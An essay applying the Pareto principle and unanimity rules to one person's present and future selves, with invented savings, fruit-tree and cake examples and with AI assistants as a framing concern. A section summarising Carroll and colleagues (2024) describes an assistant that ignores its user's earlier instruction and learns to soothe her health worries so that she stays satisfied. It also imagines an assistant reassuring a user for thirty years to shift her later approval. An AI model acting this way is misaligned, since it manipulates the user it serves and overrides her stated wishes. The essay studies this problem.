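# Treating one user's present and future selves as separate parties under the Pareto principle

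## Selves, preferences and the Pareto principle

The Pareto principle holds that when everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. The rule comes from welfare economics, which studies how to judge whether one outcome is better than another for a group, and is named after the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). The group's members are usually separate people, but some economists have also applied the rule to one person's earlier and later selves.

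In the running example, which is invented, a woman aged 30 asks an AI assistant to help her withdraw all her retirement savings and put the money into a business. She wants it to fill in the forms, estimate the tax and draft a letter to the provider. If the assistant helps and the business fails, she may wish at 60 that it had refused. If it refuses, she may be grateful for the pension, or she may resent having spent thirty years working for somebody else. Most people would say that the money and the decision belong to the woman at 30, and perhaps that settles it, but the woman at 60 could object that the money was also hers and she had no say.

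### One person as a series of selves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a comparison that someone makes between options from her own standpoint, such as preferring a business to a pension. Simply wanting a business is not a preference in this sense, because it doesn't compare the business with anything else.

A utility is a number that records such a ranking. If she ranks the business above the pension, the business gets the higher number, and any other numbers in the same order would do. The economist Robert Strotz uses utility this way in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He assumes that a person can rank every possible path of consumption over the coming years, then assigns numbers that preserve the ranking. He admits in a footnote that his phrase "instantaneous utility function" is "doubtless a misnomer", since the number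 need not measure anything the person feels at that instant.

He asked whether a person who makes the best plan he can for using a fixed stock of goods over a number of years will stick to it. The person stays free to reconsider, and everything turns out as he foresaw, including his own later desires. In general he will not stick to the plan unless he discounts future satisfactions at a constant rate, because the weight he gives to a date changes as the date comes closer. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a person prefers a plan at one time and rejects it when the time to act comes, without having learned anything new. A man who cancels a picnic because it has started to rain is therefore consistent.

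Someone who knows he will not follow his own plan can try to bind himself in advance. Strotz, for example, took his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used. The commitment plan is the one the earliest self would choose if it could bind all the later selves. If binding is impossible, the person can only choose the best plan that he will actually carry out.

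Strotz describes a man who drops yesterday's plan as "a different person with a new discount function", and a person over a lifetime as "an infinity of individuals". He compares these individuals to a family of brothers who each care about the others to some degree. The oldest always divides the yearly income of an estate, and everyone knows that one brother will die each year, beginning with the oldest. The current head of the family may tie the money up in an irrevocable trust, or he may give generously to his favourites now because he knows that his successor will favour others. Because the brothers' preferences differ, it does not help to ask what "the family" wants. For the same reason, Strotz thought that consumer sovereignty, the idea that people should get what they themselves choose, loses its meaning when applied to choices over time. Whether a man should be free to sell himself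 into bondage for an immediate pleasure depends on the date at which he is treated as sovereign, and Strotz did not claim to know which date that should be.

The economist Thomas Schelling arrived at a similar picture from everyday behaviour. His *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) describes two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch the late film tonight. The first makes sure that his room has a television. The second asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The first guest's wants change, but something like a manager looks after all of them evenhandedly. The second guest has no such manager and consists of "impermanent selves" that take turns in command, each with strong views about what happens during the others' turns. Schelling argues that such a person's decisions look less like one individual's rational choice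 than like the choices of a small group whose members are never in the room together and so can hardly bargain. He claimed only that people act *as if* this were so, and it is open to doubt whether the selves are real enough to count as parties.

A self is the user during one period, with the preferences and beliefs she holds then. In the two economists' standard cases, an earlier self worries about what a later self will do. The savings example also has two selves, but the later one, the woman at 60, has no decision to make. The money has been gone for thirty years, and she can only be glad or sorry about it. Her regret is therefore not time inconsistency in the strict sense. The example would involve time inconsistency if she had resolved at 25 never to touch the account and then asked for the money at 30 without having learned anything new.

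### Comparing options without weighing one self against another

One way to settle a disagreement between two selves is to follow the preferences of one of them. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, report that behavioural economists typically judge a person's welfare by the preferences of the earliest self, because they regard later departures from that self's goals as failures of self-control. Critics find this arbitrary and see no reason why the wishes of the first self, who no longer exists, should bind every later one.

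Another option is to weigh one self's gain against the other's loss, but both founders of the approach were pessimistic about this. Many economists deny that there is any way to test whether one person's pleasure outweighs another's pain, and Schelling found the same problem within a single person. In an early film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them not to, but afterwards shows no sign of a grudge. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, since he too would have thanked the sailors. Then he began to wonder what his thanks would prove, since he would no longer be facing the hot iron when he gave them. He concluded that he could no more settle whether his own life was worth the pain than he could weigh one stranger's pain against another's life.

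Pareto's criterion is attractive because it needs no such weighing. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available change from it would be a Pareto improvement. In symbols, with $U_t(x)$ for the number that self $t$ gives to option $x$, option $x$ is a Pareto improvement on $y$ when

$$U_t(x) \ge U_t(y) \text{ for every } t, \quad \text{and} \quad U_t(x) > U_t(y) \text{ for at least one } t.$$

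Caliendo and Findley use a more demanding version for the selves of one person, in which every self must be strictly better off. The Pareto principle adds a recommendation to the comparison, which is that whatever every party prefers should be preferred overall. It gives no recommendation where the parties disagree.

Suppose the woman has three options, which her two selves rank as follows. The figures are invented, and nobody at 30 could know the right-hand column for certain.

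| Option | Self at 30 | Self at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw all the savings | 10 | 2 |
| Withdraw a quarter | 7 | 6 |
| Leave the savings alone | 4 | 5 |

Moving from the bottom row to the middle one is a Pareto improvement. The self at 30 gets a modest start for her business, and the self at 60 is glad to have tried and still has most of her pension. Leaving the savings alone is therefore not efficient. The other two options are both efficient, because each is one self's favourite and any move away from it would make that self worse off. This includes emptying the account, even though it is the worst outcome for the self at 60.

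The figures show only how each self ranks the options, so they can be compared within a column but not added across a row. The row totals are 12, 13 and 9, which puts the middle option first. But replacing the 10, 7 and 4 for the self at 30 with 100, 7 and 4 would represent the same ranking and give the top row the highest total by a wide margin. The Pareto comparisons are the same with either set of figures.

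The Pareto principle applies regardless of why each party holds her preferences. The self at 30 may want to withdraw a quarter of her savings for a business because she expects it to make her rich. The self at 60 may approve because the business failed early and she gave up the idea before losing much. Mongin (2016) argues that such agreement can be spurious even among reflective people who can all give reasons, because the problem lies in how their reasons differ.

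### The unanimity test and its baseline

Doing what everyone prefers is different from doing nothing unless everyone agrees, and this difference decides the case of the woman and her savings. The two rules are easy to confuse. Dougherty and Edward (2011) note in *Clarifying Concepts* that several authors have treated the Pareto criterion and the voting rule of unanimity as almost interchangeable. Kenneth Arrow called the Pareto principle a unanimity principle, and James Buchanan called unanimity rule the "political counterpart" of the Pareto criterion.

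The Pareto principle ranks withdrawing a quarter of the savings above leaving them alone. It does not rank emptying the account against leaving it alone, because the two selves disagree about which is better. An assistant whose only rule was the Pareto principle could therefore help the user withdraw everything without breaking that rule.

The unanimity test is a different rule. It permits an action $a$ only if no self ends up worse off than under a baseline $b$, the outcome against which gains and losses are measured. That is, $a$ passes if $U_t(a) \ge U_t(b)$ for every self $t$. Suppose the baseline is that the assistant does nothing and the savings stay where they are. Emptying the account then fails, because it takes the self at 60 from 5 to 2. She has a veto in the sense that any action that leaves her worse off is blocked, whether or not she objects and even if she won't exist for another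 thirty years. The self at 30 has a veto too, but it never blocks anything because no action in the table would put her below her baseline of 4.

The test is stricter than the Pareto principle about what an assistant may do, but it never requires the assistant to help. Doing nothing always passes because it is the baseline, so it can't leave either self worse off than the baseline. An assistant could therefore pass the test while refusing help that would make both selves better off. Under the Pareto principle, helping would be better.

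Requiring everyone's consent has a drawback familiar from political theory. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), started from unanimity as a protection for the individual. One objection, made in a Liberty Fund essay (2015), is that every act in the protected area becomes a matter for collective decision and remains forbidden until everybody allows it. If the parties are one woman's selves at every age, that area could include much of her life.

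Much also depends on the baseline. Suppose that, after a refusal, the woman would empty the account herself on her provider's website. Doing nothing then leads to the top row of the table, 10 and 2. Helping her to withdraw everything passes the test, because it changes nothing for either self. Steering her towards withdrawing a quarter fails, because the self at 30 would drop from 10 to 7. The younger self now holds the effective veto that the older self held before, although neither self's preferences have changed. The Pareto principle's verdicts stay the same, since it compares options two at a time and needs no baseline.

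Writers on divided selves have used various baselines. Caliendo and Findley start from what would happen if each self acted in turn and correctly foresaw how the later ones would behave. They find that the commitment plan can leave every self better off than under this baseline if there are enough selves. In *Liberal parentalism*, Polemarchakis (2021) describes a proposal for a parent who can bind a child when the child cannot bind himself. The parent should intervene only if the child finds the result at least as good, in every period, as what he would have done alone, and better in at least one. Both baselines are forecasts of what people do when left to themselves. The baseline could instead be what the person is entitled to, or what she asked for last year, and the Pareto definitions don't specify which to use.

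### Why the question arises for AI assistants

Friends and strangers have long had to take sides between a person's selves. Schelling mentions a hostess who serves grapefruit to a guest on a diet, and asks what someone should do if he has promised to restrain a friend and the friend later releases him from the promise. An AI assistant faces the same problem and has more trouble avoiding it, because it hears only from the self making the request but may serve the same person for years. It could help a woman spend her pension savings at 30 and still be working for her at 60.

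An AI assistant can also change what its user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the usual methods for making AI systems act on people's preferences represent those preferences with a single fixed reward function, a formula for scoring outcomes. In their example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. This is an ordinary conflict between two selves. In their second version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. It ignores her first instruction and supports the unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though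 her earlier self would have been horrified.

In the savings example, the assistant may have influenced the numbers in the right-hand column of the table. If it tells the woman for thirty years that she chose well, her older self's 2 might rise to a 5, and emptying the account would then pass the unanimity test when the baseline is leaving the savings untouched. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having influenced someone when her preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had it always done nothing. They therefore use inaction as the baseline both for what a person comes to want and for how well off she is.

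## Which selves count as parties

The savings example has two parties, the woman at 30 and the woman at 60, but the Pareto definitions don't require two. She could count as a single party throughout her life, which would leave no older self to block the withdrawal, or as a separate party each year, which would give her dozens of older selves who could block it.

### Parfit on later selves

The best-known argument for counting more than one self as a party comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit distinguishes two relations between a person now and a person later. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping the same character. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of those links. A woman of 60 may be continuous with herself at 30, yet remember little of being 30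 and share few of the aims she had then. Parfit argues that a person's survival involves only physical and psychological facts like these, just as a nation's existence involves only its citizens living and acting together on its territory.

If he is right, a person's special concern for her own future has to rest on these relations. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over the decades, so Parfit concludes that it can't be irrational to care less about parts of one's future to which one is less connected. People who wreck their own later lives then can't be criticized as irrational, as they usually are, but Parfit still thought they deserved criticism on moral grounds. His example is a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. The boy doesn't identify with the man he will become, and feels about him roughly as he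 feels about his friends' aged parents. It would be wrong to expose one of those parents to the risk of an early and painful death, and Parfit concludes that it is also wrong to expose the man to it, since future selves, like future generations, "have no vote" and cannot defend themselves.

This is a reason to list the woman at 60 as a party, but it doesn't justify giving her a veto. Parfit suggests two explanations of why great imprudence is wrong. The first is that it increases the total amount of suffering. On that view, a large enough gain at 30 could justify a loss at 60, which the unanimity test never allows. The second is that people have special obligations to their future selves, as they have to their children or patients, but such obligations don't usually rule out every loss. Parfit thinks others should prevent great imprudence, by coercion if necessary, but only when someone does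 herself great harm "for no good reason", and many people would call starting a business a good reason. He also accepts that people do better to learn from their own mistakes, and that it is harder for outsiders to know what is a mistake.

Parfit's argument also fits the Pareto criterion awkwardly, because connectedness is a matter of degree, while under the criterion someone either counts as a party or doesn't. Parfit left it to the speaker to decide where one self ends and the next begins, and warned that talk of successive selves suits only sharp breaks. Where someone changes gradually, he recommended talking about degrees of connectedness instead.

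### Replies that keep the person whole

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She then asks what makes anyone a single person even now, when they may be sitting in a chair, tapping a foot, feeling thirsty and wanting several incompatible things. She answers that a person has one body and has to act. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of some patients' brains, and Korsgaard imagines two such halves disagreeing about what to do and sending contradictory orders to the limbs. Neither half can achieve anything until they somehow agree.

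Korsgaard extends the point to a whole life. Careers, friendships and families take years, so anyone who wants them has to identify with the person who will carry them on. She thinks that having one life to lead makes someone one person, which reverses the usual explanation. She also doubts that the idea of a "merely present self" has any clear meaning for someone who is acting, since even a trivial choice extends into the future.

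On this view the savings example has one party. The woman still has to reach agreement with herself, but she does so by deliberating before she acts, and the Pareto principle then adds nothing to her decision. This is persuasive while she is carrying out her plan, but less so when she is 60, her business closed decades ago, and the only result she still lives with is the missing pension. Jonny Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, criticizes the whole strategy of accepting Parfit's account of identity and then setting it aside on practical grounds. Korsgaard herself holds that someone can change drastically and remain the same person if she brought about the change, but not if wholly external forces did. She admits that the line is hard to draw when, for instance, a tragedy changes someone. Alice, whose assistant learned to soothe away her worries about her health,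 would be another hard case.

Robert Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, also defends the idea of a continuing person, but one who may change his mind at his own expense. His character Joe can buy a lottery ticket for £11, with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can sell it back for £9 in the next period. Joe likes risk when unhappy and dislikes it when happy, and the two moods are equally likely in each period. Sugden treats the moods as two selves and starts with Joe unhappy.

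| Outcome | Unhappy Joe | Happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Never buys | 0 | 0 |
| Buys, then sells | −1 | −1 |
| Buys and keeps the ticket | 2 | −2 |

Unhappy Joe buys, because he has an even chance of 2 or −1, which averages 0.5. If his mood then improves, he sells, and he ends up with no ticket and £2 less. Both selves rank this below never buying, so never buying would have been a Pareto improvement.

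Each of Joe's two selves would like to remove one of his options, but unhappy Joe would abolish selling and happy Joe would abolish buying. The Pareto principle can't rank a ban on buying against leaving Joe free, because unhappy Joe expects 0.5 from freedom and happy Joe expects −1.5, while both expect 0 from the ban.

Sugden shows that no weighted average of the two selves favours leaving Joe free, but he thinks Joe can reasonably value his freedom most. He suggests that the continuing Joe is whichever self is acting at the time. This Joe acted on his wish to buy and later on his wish to sell. He can admit he lost £2 without blaming an alien self or a weak will. He values being able to act on his current preferences, and may go on valuing this however often they change.

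On this account, the Pareto comparison of outcomes is still correct, but Joe doesn't have to accept it as the measure of how his life should go. The woman at 60 could likewise say that she had wanted the business and had got it. It is less certain that she would, since she lost more than Joe, who lost only £2. Sugden leaves aside cases in which people want to be constrained, and says he might support laws to stop people from making decisions with serious long-term consequences while drunk. Christian Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, objected that Sugden's standard assumes that people unsure of their future preferences will reject every kind of self-constraint. Sugden replied, in a paper with the same title, that his "responsible agent" can still pursue self-development, and that people want to constrain themselves less often than Schubert suggests.

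An older reply is that a sacrifice within one life is repaid to the person who made it. Parfit imagines that someone could impose a hardship on a child, either to give the child a greater benefit as an adult or to give a similar benefit to a younger brother. Most people think it matters who benefits, and that the hardship is at least not unfair if the child does. They also think it right for a doctor to choose the operation that will cause an unconscious patient the least total suffering, even if all of it falls within one period. In the savings example the repayment came first, since the woman who bears the loss at 60 is also the person who had the business.

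This reply makes the whole life the party, so a gain in one period can make up for a loss in another. Somebody then has to judge whether the gain was large enough. Schelling could not make that kind of judgement about Captain Ahab's leg, and the Pareto criterion was supposed to avoid it. Parfit also doubted that a later gain always fully compensates for an earlier loss. If the child and the adult are only weakly connected, he suggested, the adult's benefit might have to be much greater than the child's burden to justify it. He considered a more extreme view, on which compensation requires a deep fact of identity that doesn't exist, so nothing at one time can make up for anything at another. The scenery a climber is enjoying could still compensate her for a freezing wind at that moment, but dinner later could not. Parfit thought this view could be defended and could equally be denied.

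### Where to divide a life

If a life contains more than one party, it can be divided in several ways, which give different numbers of parties. In the invented example in the table below, the woman leaves her savings alone at 30, reconsiders at 41 and 55, and comes to prefer security to adventure at 45.

| How to divide the years from 30 to 60 | Where a new self begins | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Nowhere | 1 |
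| By change of preferences | At 45 | 2 |
| By decision point | At 41 and 55 | 3 |
| By calendar year | At every birthday | 31 |

Dividing a life into selves by calendar period is easy, but the length of the period is arbitrary. In *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?* (1997), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner mentions Edward Albee's play *Three Tall Women*, whose characters are one woman at 26, 52 and 92. The play could just as well have shown her at five ages. Jeff Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) defends a theory on which each agent lasts only a few seconds, though it argues that we are still responsible for most of our past actions. On that theory, one person would have more than a hundred million selves between the ages of 30 and 60.

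Dividing by decision point suits economists such as Strotz, who want to know what each self will do when its turn comes. But it leaves out any self that only lives with the results. If the woman empties the account at 30, she has no later decisions to make about it, so one self covers all thirty years instead of three. The withdrawal itself removes the separate veto that the woman at 60 would have wanted to use against it.

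Dividing by preferences comes closest to the reason for having several parties, which is that they disagree. The philosopher Eleonora Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, treats an earlier and a later self as distinct if the person has changed her core principles of action, and as identical if she has not. The restriction to core principles matters because other preferences can change within minutes. Sugden imagines a woman who strongly prefers pasta for dinner when asked at 10:00 and chicken when asked again at 10:30. He also reports experiments in which people who face the same choice twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. If every such change created a party, much of the disagreement between the parties would be noise. Preferences can also come back, as Joe's do with his moods, and it is unclear whether a woman who wants adventure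 again at 58 is a third self or the first one returning.

The number of parties matters most when a plan is good overall but includes a bad period. Suppose that withdrawing a quarter of her savings gives the woman one miserable year, at 34, but makes the rest of her thirties better. A single self covering the whole decade can decide that the bad year was worth it. If each year has its own self, the self at 34 is worse off than under the baseline, so the withdrawal fails the unanimity test.

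This holds more generally. Let $U_1, \dots, U_{10}$ be the scores of ten one-year selves, and let the score of the ten-year self be $F(U_1, \dots, U_{10})$, where $F$ never falls when none of the yearly scores falls. If all ten accept an action, so does the ten-year self:

$$U_i(a) \ge U_i(b) \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad F(U_1(a), \dots, U_{10}(a)) \ge F(U_1(b), \dots, U_{10}(b)).$$

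The reverse doesn't follow, as the year at 34 shows, so splitting selves into shorter ones can add vetoes but can't remove any. When parties disagree, the Pareto principle doesn't forbid any option but leaves the options unranked, and adding parties can add disagreements. In effect, the length of a self determines how much weighing a person may do for herself, because she can trade one year against another within a self but not between selves.

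Viganò's method seems the most reasonable of these for an AI assistant, because it adds a party only where a disagreement is lasting. Someone still has to decide which preferences are core, and a gradual change of principles raises the same difficulty Parfit found in talk of successive selves.

### Selves that exist only if a choice is made

So far the woman has had one future, and the difficulty has been how to divide it. Some choices also determine what the later self will be like. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew writes that he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he knew becoming a parent might change what he valued. He names Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) as the work closest to his own.

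One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity, although he expects that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The retired Fernando will exist whichever option he chooses, so he can be a party, like the woman at 60. Aneri's choice, by contrast, will probably affect what her future self values. She can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. With her present values, she would be happy in the conservation job and frustrated in the police. But people tend to take on values that suit their work, so if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity more. The police job would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. The following figures are invented to match her case.

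| Path | Self that A produces | Self that B produces |
|---|---|---|
| A: join the police | 8 | 3 |
| B: take the conservation job | 2 | 7 |

The figures off the diagonal record how each self would rank the life she doesn't lead. The 2 records how the police officer would rank a life in conservation by the values she has acquired on path A. It doesn't measure how she would fare in that life, because she never exists on path B. The 8 and the 7 can't be compared, since they belong to different selves. Pettigrew's solution requires such comparisons, because it gives each self a weight and averages their utilities.

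If only the selves who will actually exist count as parties, the table doesn't settle which path Aneri should choose. Whichever job she takes, her only later self will prefer the path she chose. The police officer prefers path A by 8 to 2, and the conservation officer prefers path B by 7 to 3. Counting the present Aneri, who exists on both paths, helps a little. She prefers the conservation job, so everyone who exists on path B endorses it, while on path A the present and later selves disagree. But the Pareto principle doesn't rank options when the parties disagree, so it still doesn't rule out joining the police.

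Pettigrew also describes a case in which either choice leads to a future self who regrets it. Cheragh is considering writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Pettigrew compares her to someone in Bykvist's paper who is considering marriage. If only actual selves count and the baseline is not writing, the unanimity test stops an assistant from helping Cheragh write the novel, and she is left regretting that she didn't write it.

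The approval of a self whom the choice creates can also be poor evidence that the choice was good. In an example of Pettigrew's, Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She now strongly prefers to wait, but if she doesn't wait, she will most likely come to love that child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy child she could have had. Few people would take this later gladness as a reason not to wait. Her case resembles the non-identity problem in the fourth part of Parfit's book, which is that people can't claim a policy harmed them if they would never have lived without it.

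One way to avoid judging a choice by the self it creates is to count only the selves who would exist without the AI. If Aneri would take the conservation job without an assistant, the conservation officer is the only later self who counts. An assistant may not steer Aneri into the police, because that would take this self from 7 to 3. This rule also prevents an assistant from justifying its actions with approval it has produced itself. If the woman at 60 approved of emptying her account only because the assistant had spent thirty years reassuring her, her approval would not count. The drawback is that the rule ignores the person who will actually live with the result. Aneri might thrive in the police, but the rule would still forbid steering her there because of the loss to a conservation officer who never existed.

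The remaining possibility is to count every self that some available choice could produce. With only paths A and B, this rule blocks the same move as before. The difference appears with a third path, C, a better conservation post that produces the same later self as path B. The conservation officer gives it 9, and the police officer, who dislikes its lack of structure, gives it 1. The next table applies the unanimity test to the later selves, with path B as the baseline.

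| Later selves who count | From B to A | From B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Those who will in fact exist | Passes (8 against 2) | Passes (9 against 7) |
| Those who would exist without the AI | Fails (3 against 7) | Passes (9 against 7) |
| All reachable selves | Fails (3 against 7) | Fails (1 against 2) |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the police officer vetoes a change from one conservation job to a better one, although she would exist in neither case. As the list of reachable selves grows, one of them is likely to object to almost any help. Viganò accepts that a person may have indefinitely many possible future selves, but she doesn't require them all to agree. She wants the present self to protect what any of them would need to live by their own principles, such as health, education and an adequate income. A young athlete, for example, may specialize in her sport as long as she also gets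 enough other education to change course later. This gives every possible self a minimum without letting each one veto any loss to herself. For the woman with the savings, it might mean keeping enough for a modest pension.

Past selves raise a similar problem, because they no longer exist on any path. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now wants only to study physics. She receives offers to do both on the same day. Viganò reports that Bykvist (2003) would count a past preference about the present only if the person still shares it. Under this rule, Blandine's earlier self could never block anything her present self wants.

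For an AI assistant, counting only actual selves is the riskiest choice, because the assistant can influence who those selves turn out to be. Counting the selves who would exist without its influence is safer, but causes problems for people who want to change. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. He also wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and expects that he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail. Suppose he asks an assistant to help him arrange this, and that without its help he would stay as he is. Whether the unchanged Giang would object depends on whether we count his low opinion of joking or his wish to think better of it.

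## What each self's preferences cover

In the savings table, the woman at 60 preferred withdrawing a quarter of the money to leaving it alone, because she was glad to have tried to run a business. Her ranking makes sense only if she still cares about what she did at 30. If she cared only about her comfort at 60, she would rank the options by the pension they left her. Withdrawing a quarter would then make her worse off than leaving the savings alone, so it would no longer be a Pareto improvement and would fail the unanimity test, even though the events of her life would be the same.

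### Weights for past, present and future

Economists describe how far a self's concern reaches with discount weights. The self multiplies the satisfaction of each period by a weight and adds up the results. Caliendo and Findley give the present a weight of 1, every later period a weight of β, and every past period a weight of γ. If $c_s$ is the satisfaction on day $s$, the self on day $t$ gives a whole path of days the score

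$$U_t(c) = \gamma \sum_{s<t} c_s + c_t + \beta \sum_{s>t} c_s.$$

The sum is taken within one self's score, so nobody has to weigh one self against another. A self with γ = 0 doesn't care about the past, and a self with both weights at 0 cares only about its own day.

When β is below 1, the person is present-biased. With β = 0.4, she values a pleasure tomorrow less than half as much as the same pleasure today, but she is indifferent between having it in ten days and in eleven. She is therefore happy to plan on waiting but unwilling to wait when the day comes. This is a simple form of the time inconsistency that Strotz described.

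### The fruit tree

In Caliendo and Findley's main example, a woman plants a tree on day 0, and it bears one fruit a day from day 1. She can eat each fruit unripe on the day it appears, which is worth 1 to her, or ripe the next day, which is worth 2. After that it rots. On day 0 all the fruit lies in the future, so she wants to wait for every fruit to ripen, and this is her commitment plan.

On day 1, however, she values the unripe fruit at 1 and the ripe one at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so she eats it unripe. She knows she will do the same every day until the tree bears its last fruit, a day before it dies. The next table shows how the self on day 1 scores the commitment plan and what would happen without it. Caliendo and Findley call every day after the planting a decision point, including the last, when she can only eat what is left.

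| Decision points | What would happen anyway | Commitment plan | Scores on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 against 0.8 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.4 against 1.6 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 against 2.4 |

The self on day 1 objects to the plan when there are two decision points, but when there are three, she and all the other selves accept it. If γ is also 0.4, the self on day 2 scores the plan at 2.8, against 1.4 for the alternative, and the self on day 3 scores it at 2.8 against 0.8. The self on day 0 prefers the plan by definition.

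The threshold follows from the scores on day 1. With $T$ decision points, the plan gives her $T-1$ ripe fruits, all of them in the future, which are worth $2\beta(T-1)$. Otherwise she gets one unripe fruit now and $T-2$ later, which are worth $1 + \beta(T-2)$. She prefers the plan when

$$2\beta(T-1) > 1 + \beta(T-2), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad T > \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

With β = 0.4 this means more than 2.5 decision points, so three are enough. With β = 0.1 it takes eleven. The formula applies only when β is below one half, because a more patient person would wait for the fruit without a plan.

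If ripe fruit is only a third better than unripe fruit, waiting brings less, and agreement takes longer to appear. For an unripe value $u$ and a ripe value $r$, the condition becomes

$$T > 2 + \frac{u - \beta r}{\beta (r - u)}.$$

Setting $u = 3$, $r = 4$ and β = 0.4 gives 5.5, so the selves need six decision points. With β = 0.1 they need 29.

Adding selves makes agreement easier because it makes leaving everyone free worse for the self on day 1, compared with the commitment plan. She would most like to eat today's fruit now and have all the later selves wait. The commitment plan differs from this only in what happens to the first fruit, so it always leaves her 0.2 worse off. Freedom leaves her 0.4 worse off for each later fruit that somebody eats unripe. With two decision points, nobody eats a later fruit unripe, so freedom gives her exactly what she wants. With three, somebody eats one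 unripe, and freedom is already worse for her than the plan. In Caliendo and Findley's words, the power to influence the outcome becomes "diffuse", and the outcome moves further and further from what any of the selves would like.

This is consistent with the earlier result that splitting a life into shorter selves can add vetoes but can't remove any. That result holds the options fixed and divides the same years more finely. Here each extra day adds a self with a veto, but it also adds another fruit that the person will eat too early if left alone. The baseline is now so much worse than the plan that no self falls below it under the plan.

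The agreement disappears if each self cares only about her own day. The self on day 1 then gets 1 from eating the first fruit and 0 from waiting, no matter how many fruits would come later. Once she has eaten it, the self on day 2 has only that day's new fruit, from which she too can get at most 1 that day, and so on until the tree dies. Letting each self eat unripe fruit is therefore Pareto efficient, however many selves there are. An assistant that treated its user's selves as caring only about their own days would find nothing to improve, although ripe fruit is worth twice as much.

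### How much the past counts

The self on day 1 has no past, so γ doesn't affect her score. Caliendo and Findley also prove that, for any γ below 1, if she accepts the commitment plan, all later selves do too. γ matters more in their other example. Someone has a cake that doesn't spoil and can eat some of it each day. Her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the slice, so each further mouthful adds less. On day 0 she wants equal slices, but each self then takes more than an equal share of what is left.

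Suppose β is 0.5 and the cake has to last four days. Under Caliendo and Findley's formulas, she eats 40 percent of it on day 1, then 30, 20 and 10 percent on the following days, while the plan gives her 25 percent each day. The figures below show how much each self's score would rise or fall if she kept to the plan.

| Self | Past counts for nothing (γ = 0) | Past counts as much as the present (γ = 1) |
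|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Day 2 | +0.39 | −0.08 |
| Day 3 | +0.68 | +0.03 |
| Day 4 | +0.92 | +0.49 |

All four selves prefer the plan if they give the past no weight, but the day 2 self objects if she gives it full weight. Without the plan, she would have eaten 70 percent of the cake by the end of her day, and she counts yesterday's large slice as fully as today's. She starts to object when γ, the weight on the past, passes about 0.82. At γ = 1, the selves need eight days, rather than four, before they all agree. Across the values Caliendo and Findley tried, with β from 0.2 to 0.8 and γ from 0 to 1, the number of days needed ranges from four to nine.

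How strongly a later self prefers the plan also depends on how much she cares about the past. Suppose the cake has to last a week, β is 0.8, and each further day of delay lowers the value of a slice by another 5 percent. The plan leaves about 12 percent of the cake for day 7, compared with 8 percent without it. A self on day 7 who ignores the past would give up a third of the cake to have had the plan. If she discounted the past as she does the future, she would give up less than 7 percent, because she still takes some pleasure in the earlier slices.

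Nobody knows which value of γ is right. Caliendo and Findley took up the question because the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had complained that studies of multiple selves typically assume people get nothing from past consumption. Bernheim and Rangel saw no empirical basis for this or any other specific assumption, because economists infer preferences from choices and people can't choose between pasts. They therefore recommended looking for changes that are improvements under a wide range of assumptions about the past. The four-day cake plan fails that standard, but an eight-day plan with the same β meets it.

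Even this range leaves out people who value the past more than the present. In the fruit tree example with three decision points, the self on day 2 would reject the plan if γ were above 1.8, because the plan leaves her no fruit from day 1 to remember. Few people would give past fruit that much weight, but a woman of 60 who thinks of her failed business as the best thing she ever did might give it that much. She would not have wanted an assistant to protect her pension at the expense of the business.

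A self who gives the past less weight than the present will tend to have regrets, even about a life that went according to plan. In slides from 2014, Caliendo and Findley distinguish this regret from time inconsistency. Their older saver wants to save less from now on than she originally planned, but she also wishes she had saved more in the past than she planned. In *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, Findley (2016) reports that later selves wish earlier ones had saved more even when the person's choices are perfectly consistent. The only exception is someone who values the past exponentially more than the present.

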